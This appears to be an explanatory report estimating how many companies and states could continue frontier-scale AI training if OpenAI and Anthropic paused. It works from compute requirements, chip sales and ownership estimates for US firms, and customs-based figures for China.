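# How many actors could sustain frontier-scale AI training if the leaders stopped

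## The question, and how much computing a frontier training run needs

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. To train one, a developer passes vast amounts of text, code and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips that work together for months. Few organisations train models at the largest scale. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the capability index in *Data Insights*, a series from the research institute Epoch AI, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 two points behind. Anthropic released two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. On that evidence OpenAI and Anthropic were the leaders in late 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta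 and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX) also train very large models, and a wider halt would have to include them.

If the leaders stopped training new models, how many other actors could carry on? An actor here means a company or state that could decide by itself to start a frontier training run and could finish it.

### The dispute over a halt

The question became practical in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that by July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI development. The signatories also said that no laboratory could slow down alone because the competition was too fierce.

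Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, makes the same point in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. It says a single laboratory could pause immediately, but this "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing. A lone pause might also do harm if the least cautious developers used the time to catch up. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way everyone could verify. It thinks a pause would be meaningful only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions.

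In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) agrees that one laboratory's pause would accomplish little. He describes a collective action problem in which all might gain by stopping together, but each has reason to continue. He cites a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, that asked every laboratory to pause its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. An analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) made a similar argument about countries, expecting rivals to ignore a pause and take the lead unless China and others accepted strict verification.

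The same analyst called Anthropic's essay strategic marketing. That may be unfair, but a firm that sells frontier models has a reason to believe that stopping alone is pointless, so its opinion shouldn't be enough to settle the question.

The opposing view is that the leaders would be hard to replace. Large training runs need chips, money and experienced staff in quantities that few organisations have, so a halt by a handful of firms might hold the frontier still for some time. History lends this some support. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts, for each year, the notable models whose training took more than a tenth of the computing of the largest run. The historical median is three. (These are models and not developers, and one company can train two of them.)

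Both views depend on how many capable actors there are and what exactly they can do. If OpenAI and Anthropic halted and a firm close behind them continued, that firm would soon pass the point where they stopped, and the halt would have changed little except which firm led. A firm that could only reach the leaders' level from last year would become the most advanced active developer without advancing the frontier. The number of capable actors also matters for agreements, because a pact among four firms is simpler than one among twenty in six countries.

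### What "carrying on" and "stopping" can mean

The least demanding ability is repeating last year's largest run. The amount of computing is fixed, and its cost falls as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Matching this year's largest run takes about five times as much computing as repeating last year's, if the growth rate since 2020 has held. A newcomer that matched it would be roughly level with the firms that stopped, at least in scale.

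Sustaining a frontier programme is much harder than either. It requires one large run after another, each several times the size of the last, along with the experiments that prepare for them. Actors that can do this will keep advancing the frontier year after year. If an actor has to spend all its money and borrow every chip it can to match a single run, it may have nothing left for the next one. A count of actors that could match one run therefore doesn't show how many could sustain a programme.

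The result also depends on what happens to the chips the leaders use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware. They rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. If the two firms stopped training but kept their leases and used the chips to serve customers with existing models, everyone else would face the same tight chip market as before.

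If the firms gave up their leases, the chips would go to whoever could pay, and an actor that had been short of computing might then have enough. How many chips would come free depends on whether the firms kept selling access to their current models. OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference, the running of finished models for users. Halting R&D alone might therefore free about half of its fleet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a large transfer of this kind, in which Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre that its competitor xAI had built for itself.

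Alternatively, the chip owners might stop too and refuse to host frontier training for anyone. Only actors with enough chips of their own could then continue, because no one could rent chips for frontier training. Google and Meta both own chips and develop models, so if they stopped training, they could easily refuse to host it as well.

### From chips to training runs

Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. The totals are so large that researchers usually write them in scientific notation, such as 1e26 for a 1 followed by 26 zeros. "Compute" means either computing capacity or the amount of computing a job uses.

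Frontier models are trained on AI chips, also called accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Nvidia's H100 is the usual unit of comparison. Its peak speed is 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and so faster to process.

No training run reaches the peak. Chips wait for data from memory and for results from other chips, and now and then a part fails and everything waits. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves in practice, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-managed run on good hardware. The number of chips then follows from one division:

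chips needed = FLOP of the run ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × length of the run in seconds)

An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs about 396 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), one chip performs about 3.4e21 FLOP. To finish in that time, a run of 1e26 FLOP needs about 29,000 chips, a run of 5e26 about 146,000, and a run of 5e27 about 1.5 million.

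Each of the assumptions can move, and the answer moves with it:

| H100s needed | 1e26 FLOP | 5e26 FLOP | 5e27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40% utilisation, 100 days | 29,000 | 146,000 | 1.5 million |
| Same, with 8-bit numbers | 15,000 | 73,000 | 730,000 |
| Same as first row, but 270 days | 11,000 | 54,000 | 540,000 |
| Same as first row, but 20% utilisation | 59,000 | 293,000 | 2.9 million |

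The 8-bit row is optimistic. It assumes that utilisation stays at 40% when the chips run twice as fast, and that the whole run can use 8-bit numbers without making the model worse. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, studied models from OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and identified only one trained at 8-bit precision, MiniMax-M2. For that model they assumed a peak of 1,513 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 8-bit training reduces the number of chips needed by about a third, not the half shown in the table.

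Training for longer is a surer way to reduce the number of chips needed, up to a point. Since 2020 the length of frontier language-model runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, according to Epoch AI, which also estimates that runs beyond about nine months make little economic sense. Chips and training methods improve so quickly that a developer who starts later, with better ones, can overtake one who started earlier. Epoch's central estimate is that frontier runs will reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, growth in training compute has to come from more or faster chips. An actor that only wants to repeat an old run can use far fewer chips by running them for longer. Nine months on 54,000 H100s would do the same work as 100 days on 146,000.

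Utilisation probably matters most for actors outside the leading firms. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for the main phase of training on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips. For reinforcement learning, a later phase in which a model generates attempts at a task and learns from the scores, they assumed 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. This phase has become a larger part of training since 2024, which lowers average utilisation. There has been little general improvement to offset this. Among 22 models with usable data, Epoch AI found that utilisation had risen by a factor of only about 1.1 a year.

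Real fleets mix several kinds of chip, so comparing them requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts each chip into H100-equivalents, or H100e, by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e and Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.66. About 580,000 GB200s could thus replace the 1.5 million H100s in the table. The unit measures only theoretical peak speed, so two fleets with the same H100e can perform very differently if one has poor networking. The chip counts above can be read as H100e for any chip that, like the H100, processes 16-bit numbers at half its 8-bit speed.

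### How large the largest runs are

The column of the table that applies today depends on the size of current frontier runs. The largest run with a public estimate trained Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5e26 FLOP.

A separate calculation by Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million. That is fewer hours than the formula gives, since 5e26 FLOP at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision would take about 350 million. Either xAI got far more out of its chips than 40% of their 16-bit speed, perhaps by using 8-bit numbers for part of the work, or one of the estimates is wrong. Epoch warns that both the FLOP and chip-hour estimates rest largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Spread over 100 days, 246 million hours would occupy about 102,000 H100s. Allowing for both hour estimates,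 an actor would need roughly 100,000 to 150,000 H100e to repeat Grok 4 in that time.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, allows a rough check based on hardware. Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the FLOP, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that gives a range of 1.2e26 to 5.6e26 FLOP. The largest runs of that period therefore probably each used low hundreds of millions of chip-hours, whichever company ran them.

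Developers disclose very little about training compute. In early 2025, however, Anthropic told the blogger Simon Willison that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison 2025). The two claims are consistent, since a 1e26 FLOP run costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Estimates for many other closed models are weak. In its list of models above 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude 3 Opus low-precision and explains that it inferred the compute from benchmark scores. Such an estimate can't be used as evidence of how much compute a given score requires.

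There is no published estimate for the closed models of 2026 comparable to Grok 4's. Epoch AI acknowledged in May that its data on closed frontier models after early 2025 were limited, and none of the data insights it published between September and 18 November 2026 covers the size of a newer frontier run. Epoch's *Trends in AI* estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while an earlier Epoch analysis recommended a figure of four to five. Extrapolating from Grok 4 at these rates for seventeen months gives 3.6e27 to 4.9e27 FLOP in December 2026, which is the reason for the 5e27 column. A run of that size would occupy the largest known data centre, which Epoch rates at 1.5 million H100e, for about 100 days. Such a run is physically possible, but nobody has shown that one has happened.

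The true figure may be lower. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor and still got a better model. Until 2024, developers typically used a hundred times more compute for pre-training, the long first phase on raw data, than for the post-training that follows. New reasoning methods then made post-training so productive that, by Epoch's rough estimate from limited data, a developer could cut pre-training compute about tenfold and reach the same performance. OpenAI focused on post-training. The same thing happened at other developers, and most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, even as the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year.

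This matters for counting capable actors because the largest run and the best model can belong to different companies, and an actor that can't match the largest run might still come close to the best model. Epoch expected the saving in compute to be temporary. Scaling up post-training took little compute at first because it started so small, but once it takes up a large part of the training budget, it can't grow much further unless the whole budget grows. Epoch thought in September 2025 that this point was not much more than a year away, though it allowed that shortages of data or suitable training tasks might limit the size of runs for longer.

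Fixed thresholds, by contrast, become outdated as training runs grow. The first model in Epoch's data to pass 1e26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. In May 2025, Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would be above that threshold by the start of 2027, with plausible scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. The ability to train a 1e26 model put a developer at the very front of the field in early 2025, but it will soon be common.

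### The experiments behind the run

The chip counts so far cover only the final run, which produces the released model. Before that run, the developer spends months on smaller runs to test which ideas work. It also generates artificial training data and trains whole models that it never releases. Together, this work costs more than the final run.

The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. Press reports on its investor documents put spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two and counted research compute as $2 billion, for a total of about $5 billion in R&D compute. It then estimated the cost of the final training run for every model OpenAI released or announced in the matching period, including GPT-4.5. These runs cost about $500 million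 in total, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending. The share is approximate because the documents dated from September 2024 and relied on projections for the last quarter, but it would have to be several times higher for final runs to make up most of the spending.

Denain and Wu repeated the analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, although the companies spent only $141 million and $216 million on R&D compute, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. Excluding one family of video models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%.

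Because these are shares of spending, they convert easily into chip-hours. A final run of 5e26 FLOP takes about 350 million H100-hours under the standard assumptions. An actor that makes one such run a year needs about 420,000 H100e running all year if final runs are 9.6% of its R&D compute, or about 180,000 if they are 22.6%, as at MiniMax. For a 5e27 run, it needs 4.2 million or 1.8 million. By comparison, Epoch's median estimate for everything OpenAI used at the end of 2025, including serving customers, is 1.7 million H100e.

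Whether the high share or the low one suits a newcomer depends on whether it only needs to match the leaders or must also continue beyond them. A follower should need fewer experiments, since the leaders have already found out what works. Denain and Wu list several ways it can learn from them: publications, rumours, close study of a finished model, and distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. MiniMax fits this idea, as Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Z.ai doesn't, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide error margins. The saving in experiments, if there is one, also applies only to work that others have already done. Once the leaders have stopped and the follower has caught up, it has to run its own exploratory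 experiments. The lower chip figure therefore suits an actor that repeats or matches the leaders' work, and something nearer the higher one suits an actor that means to sustain a programme.

Sustaining a frontier programme also gets harder as training runs grow. If each year frontier runs use five times as much computing and last 1.4 times as long, the computing power of the chips they use must grow about 3.6 times a year. Epoch finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5 times a year. On those trends, each frontier run uses a larger share of the world's supply than the one before, and fewer programmes can exist at once.

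The world's stock of AI chips sets a rough ceiling on the number of actors. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that about 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025, or 12 million if installation is slower than it assumed. Sixteen million would be enough for about 110 simultaneous runs of 5e26 FLOP, or 11 of 5e27. It would support between four and nine programmes that each make one 5e27 run a year. Epoch expected the stock to grow about threefold in 2026, which would raise the number of such programmes to between 11 and 27 by the end of the year. These counts assume that the world's chips could be divided equally among everyone who wanted to train, with none left for other work, so the real number of actors must be lower.

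## Who owns and who uses the world's AI chips: estimates from sales, company filings and power capacity

Five American companies own most of the world's AI chips. Chip makers seldom disclose how many chips they sell, and developers seldom disclose how many they use, so the public figures are estimates, most of them by Epoch AI. Epoch first estimates how many chips the makers have sold, then how many each buyer owns, and then how much computing each leading developer has available, whether owned or rented. Any error in the sales estimate carries over into the other two.

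### Counting the chips sold

Nvidia sells more AI chips than any other company but rarely reports how many. Epoch AI therefore estimates unit sales from Nvidia's quarterly reports of revenue from data-centre computing hardware, which totalled $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025. It splits this revenue among chip models using what Nvidia told investors, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. For the GB200, it assumes $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, a range pieced together from analysts' estimates and press reports.

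The assumed price is the least reliable input. If it is 10% too high, the chip count will be about 10% too low. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, so part of the revenue pays for other components. Epoch AI has fixed a bug that made its Nvidia model use higher prices than intended for 2024 and 2025 and so underestimate the number of chips.

Epoch AI's sales model can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding sales to China. The model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Because a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, the model may be undercounting the total by roughly 0.9 million H100e, even though it overcounts Hoppers. This is small compared with the 13 million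 H100e that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

The evidence for other chips is thinner. Google designs its TPUs and buys them through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates how much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from Google and divides that by a chip price estimated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon's Trainium chips, it relies mainly on a single disclosure by Amazon and partly on what it knows about large Trainium data centres. *AI Chip Sales* ranks its Trainium estimates as the least certain and its Nvidia estimates as the most certain. In most of its 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

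Converting to H100e adds another error because it ignores memory and networking, but Epoch AI points out that the conversion works best for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck. It works less well for serving users. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a new index that accounts for memory and the links between chips grew 4.6-fold in a year for AI agents' workloads, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

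Chipmakers had sold chips totaling about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but fewer were running. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, and the finished servers must then be shipped and installed. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100e were in operation, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use. Its lower estimate of 12 million assumes two quarters.

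The main evidence on the delay comes from CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, which reported that installation took about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. Delays can also affect the whole industry at once. Epoch AI mentions that overheating racks held up many GB200s for months in early 2025. A shortage of finished data centres could have the same effect. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026), Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September 2026 that his company could ship significantly more chips but wondered whether customers could deploy them.

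For a count made in December 2026, the delay between sale and installation creates uncertainty mainly about chips sold during 2026. Chips sold by the end of 2025 have had nearly a year to be installed, and most of them should be running by now.

### Dividing the chips among owners

Nvidia told investors that large cloud providers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue in most quarters of 2025, but it didn't say how much each one bought. Epoch AI estimates each company's share by taking analysts' estimates, mostly from 2024, and adjusting them to fit Nvidia's statements and the companies' capital spending. For 2025, it estimates 21% for Microsoft, about 13% for Meta, about 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% for Oracle.

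For example, Epoch AI adjusted analysts' estimate that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a falling part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was rapidly building AI data centres. Epoch AI thought this unlikely, so it used a higher share.

A share of revenue also isn't quite a share of chips, because the largest buyers pay less. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each of their dollars buys more chips than the average dollar by this factor:

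(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3% to 6%, based on a half share of the market and a discount of 5% to 10%. This correction is tiny compared with the uncertainty about each company's share. Oracle's share for 2024, for example, comes from a single analyst firm's estimate. But Nvidia's own statements limit the group's total, so an error in one hyperscaler's count is mostly offset by errors in the others'. The claim that these companies hold most of the world's AI chips is therefore much more reliable than any ranking of them.

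Custom chips are easier to attribute to owners, since Epoch AI assigns all Trainium chips to Amazon and, up to the end of 2025, all TPUs to Google. This puts Google well ahead, with an estimated 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025 (90% interval 4.25 to 5.85 million). That is about a quarter of the world total, and TPUs make up three-quarters of Google's share. Epoch estimates that Meta owned 2.31 million. It also estimates that the five hyperscalers together held 71% of the world's computing capacity in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data weren't final.

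For the other three companies, applying the revenue shares to Nvidia's 13 million H100e gives about 2.7 million for Microsoft, 1.2 million for Amazon and 0.9 million for Oracle. Microsoft and Oracle also buy chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, and Amazon has deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, equivalent to about 0.9 million H100e. Including these chips brings the rough totals to 3 million for Microsoft, 2.1 million for Amazon and 1 million for Oracle. These totals may be slightly low, because they add up to a little over 6 million, while the 71% share leaves nearly 7 million after subtracting Google and Meta.

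CoreWeave comes next, with an estimated 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including chips waiting for power, according to Epoch AI. This estimate is unusually solid because CoreWeave is a public company that does little besides rent out AI chips. It disclosed its number of chips for 2024 and its power capacity for every quarter of 2025. As a check, Epoch multiplied its estimated chip count by typical rental prices and got $4.93 billion in revenue for 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported.

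Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's chips belong to owners that Epoch can't fully list. They include dozens of smaller specialist clouds, projects backed by governments outside the US, research labs, and companies that buy chips for their own use. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it was larger than the next 15 specialist clouds in the US and Europe combined, so probably none of those 15 is nearly as large as a hyperscaler.

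OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear among the owners of AI chips in 2025 because they rent nearly all of theirs, but this is changing. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of Google's newest TPUs directly from Broadcom, which aims to supply 1 gigawatt (GW) of them in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that this is about 600,000 chips, or around 1.4 million H100e, more than Anthropic was using in total at the end of 2025. In September, Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reported that shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and custom chips for OpenAI and Meta were ramping up. Once Anthropic's chips are installed, cloud providers could no longer stop its frontier training by themselves by refusing to host it.

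### From owners to users

The number of chips a company owns can differ greatly from the number its AI developers can use. Meta also uses its chips to choose the posts and advertisements on its social networks, and about half of Google's AI computing serves its cloud business. Some companies both rent out chips and rent them from others. Google rents TPUs to Anthropic, and in 2026 it agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX, starting in October.

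In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of AI chip use by the five developers it thinks had the most computing power. The estimates cover research, training and running finished models.

| Developer | H100e used, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own disclosure of power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's fleet and an assumed share |
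| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's fleet and an assumed share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX's filings and data on its sites |

The intervals come from simulation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that a computer draws a value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The estimates can only be as good as the input ranges, some of which are educated guesses.

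The estimate for OpenAI is the firmest of the three largest. The company disclosed that its data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold at the time, and divides the added capacity by the power each kind of chip draws once installed. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, and a GB200 about 2,090. The main doubt is whether the 1.9 GW also includes power used for cooling or lost elsewhere in the building, which would mean fewer chips. Epoch gives this a 10% chance.

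A second calculation divides the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by rental prices. This gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power capacity. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Neither is likely to include the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add as much as 25%.

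The 1.4 GW power figure for Anthropic comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. Because OpenAI is a competitor with reasons to get the number wrong, Epoch uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was $6.8 billion, only 42% of OpenAI's, although its power capacity was about three-quarters of OpenAI's according to the memo. Growth late in the year and cheaper chips might explain the gap. Epoch estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips, and that a site in Mississippi with 200,000 more probably served Anthropic too. Anthropic also rents many Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere, so a total above one million H100e is plausible.

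The estimate for Google DeepMind depends much more on judgment. Epoch AI starts with Google's 4.98 million H100e and assumes that 69% was running, or 3.42 million. Of these running chips, it assumes that DeepMind's models used 35% of the half serving the cloud business and 57% of the other half. That gives DeepMind 46% of Google's running chips, or 1.58 million H100e. Google has disclosed the split between cloud and other work, but Epoch acknowledges that it had to guess the two DeepMind shares. Spending by Alphabet, Google's parent, provides some indirect support. In 2025 it spent $16.8 billion on a category that consists mostly of shared AI research, which fits a research fleet of around a million H100e.

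Meta's estimate has the same weakness. Epoch assumes that Meta Superintelligence Labs used about half of the company's 1.72 million running H100e, plus a small rented amount. Two sets of industry analysts also put the laboratory's share at around half, but Meta publishes no figure. SpaceXAI's total, by contrast, has a narrow interval because SpaceX has disclosed much of what its two large data centres near Memphis contain. (The documentation gives a slightly higher median, 635,000, because it allows for part of an expansion having been ready by the end of the year.)

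The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million that may have been running. If only 12 million were running, the total would be about half of them, although the figures for Google and Meta would also be smaller. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing. The rest was used for work such as recommending content, generating images and running open-weight models. A company that wanted to replace the leaders could therefore seek chips the leaders weren't using, if it could outbid the present users.

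All of these fleets have grown since. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple, which would bring it to over 5 million H100e by the end of 2026. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend $6 billion in the second quarter. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI put each firm at 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year, which implies that Anthropic would have nearly 5 million H100e.

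SpaceX's two data centres held about 1.4 million H100e by September. Its own developers could use around 1.1 million of that, and Anthropic was renting the rest. A lease to Google takes away another 280,000, though SpaceX is still adding chips. Google's own supply is growing faster than figures from 2025 would suggest. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter. Some of those are going to Anthropic, but the quarter's total shipments equalled two-fifths of Google's fleet at the end of 2025.

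### Firms with many chips and no leading model

Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave each have enough chips for a very large training run, but they make money by renting the chips out, and none of them makes a leading model. Microsoft and Amazon also have labs that train large general-purpose models (MAI and Nova, respectively). Epoch AI judges these labs to be much less advanced than Google's and Meta's and presumes that they use much less computing power. But its evidence on their size is poor, and it says they may have acquired a lot of computing power because their parent companies are so large. To continue the leaders' work, Microsoft and Amazon would have to move chips from paying customers to their own less advanced labs.

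Some of these owners rent chips to the leaders. Anthropic was probably using Amazon Trainium chips equivalent to 500,000 to 700,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Microsoft and Amazon would therefore be among the first to have spare chips if the leaders gave up their leases.

Oracle uses its AI chips primarily for its cloud business, and CoreWeave rents almost all of its chips to other companies. Epoch AI infers from CoreWeave's filings that two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 65% of its revenue in early 2026. Either company could host another developer's frontier training run, but it would have to build an AI lab before it could conduct its own.

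Nvidia makes AI chips and also trains its own family of models, called Nemotron. Epoch AI knows of no large fleet that Nvidia owns and runs itself, and Nvidia rents computing from specialist clouds for at least some of its training, so it doesn't count here as a firm that already has a fleet. But it had $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025 and could probably equip itself quickly by selling fewer chips to others.

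### How many US firms have enough chips

Under the standard assumptions, a training run of 5e26 FLOP takes 146,000 H100e for 100 days. A run of 5e27 FLOP takes 1.46 million for the same period, or 540,000 for nine months. The following shares show how much of each December 2025 fleet these runs would need. The fleet totals for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are the rough estimates based on revenue.

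| Company | H100e, December 2025 | 5e26 in 100 days | 5e27 in 100 days | 5e27 in nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million owned | 3% | 29% | 11% |
| Microsoft | about 3 million owned | 5% | 49% | 18% |
| Meta | 2.3 million owned | 6% | 63% | 23% |
| Amazon | about 2.1 million owned | 7% | 70% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million used | 8% | 84% | 31% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million used | 12% | too few | 45% |
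| Oracle | about 1 million owned | 15% | too few | 54% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million owned | 17% | too few | 64% |
| SpaceX | 0.62 million used | 24% | too few | 88% |

Nine US firms pass the 5e26 threshold, and none needs more than a quarter of its chips to do so. Nearly all of them could do it at the same time, because nine such runs need only 1.3 million H100e in total. This holds even though OpenAI's and Anthropic's chips are also counted in the fleets of the companies they rent from. Nine is a minimum. Tesla, which Elon Musk also runs, reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025 and would need about four months instead of 100 days. Some smaller specialist clouds may also have enough chips.

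At 5e27, the number of firms that could finish the run in 100 days falls to five: Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. OpenAI would have had to take most of its chips away from its customers, and the run would have occupied 92% of Google DeepMind's own allocation. It would have needed more than the whole allocation of Meta's AI laboratory, so Meta would have had to take chips from the systems that choose its posts and advertisements. If the run could last nine months, all nine firms could finish it, though SpaceX would have had almost nothing left for experiments.

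The 5e27 threshold is for late 2026, however, when the fleets will be larger. Anthropic should pass it easily by then. CoreWeave told investors that it would double its power capacity during 2026, which would give it around 1.8 million H100e if the new chips are Blackwells. Oracle would have about 3 million if its fleet tripled, as Epoch expected the world's stock to do. SpaceX is borderline, because its largest data centre could just complete the run in 100 days, but it has rented part of its capacity to others. On these projections, eight or nine US firms would have enough chips for a 5e27 run in 100 days.

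Chips spread over many sites are harder to use for one training run than chips in a single large cluster. This is not a major obstacle to a 5e26 run. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each had a site that set the world record for computing capacity since June 2025, when the record was 300,000 H100e. For a 5e27 run, every firm except SpaceX would probably have to link several sites or train for longer.

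A frontier programme with one 5e27 FLOP run a year needs even more, between 1.8 and 4.2 million H100e. At the end of 2025, only Google owned more than 4.2 million, though Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each owned more than 1.8 million. If all four fleets have also tripled since then, each now exceeds 4.2 million. A programme needing 4.2 million would take about 28% of Google's chips, 47% of Microsoft's, 61% of Meta's and 67% of Amazon's. OpenAI and Anthropic would each need most of the chips they use.

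If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped, seven other US firms would have the chips to repeat a training run of 5e26 FLOP, and six or seven of them could probably manage one of 5e27. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have enough chips for a programme of such runs, but of these four only Google and Meta have advanced laboratories to use them.

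## Chips in China and in other states: supply counts, customs records and satellite images

If every American firm stopped training, China would be the country most likely to continue. It has experienced AI developers, its own chip makers, and more AI computing power than any country except the US. The number of chips it has is hard to estimate because smugglers brought some in and Chinese companies rent many others in data centres abroad.

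### Where the world's chips went

Customs records can be used to estimate each country's share of AI computing capacity without relying on buyers' disclosures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an October 2026 estimate that combines customs data from around the world with domestic production figures, because customs records miss chips made and used in the same country. It estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity supplied since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips made there.

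Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, gives more detail from the same data. The US received 60% to 63% of new capacity each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing capacity, so the average chip there was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

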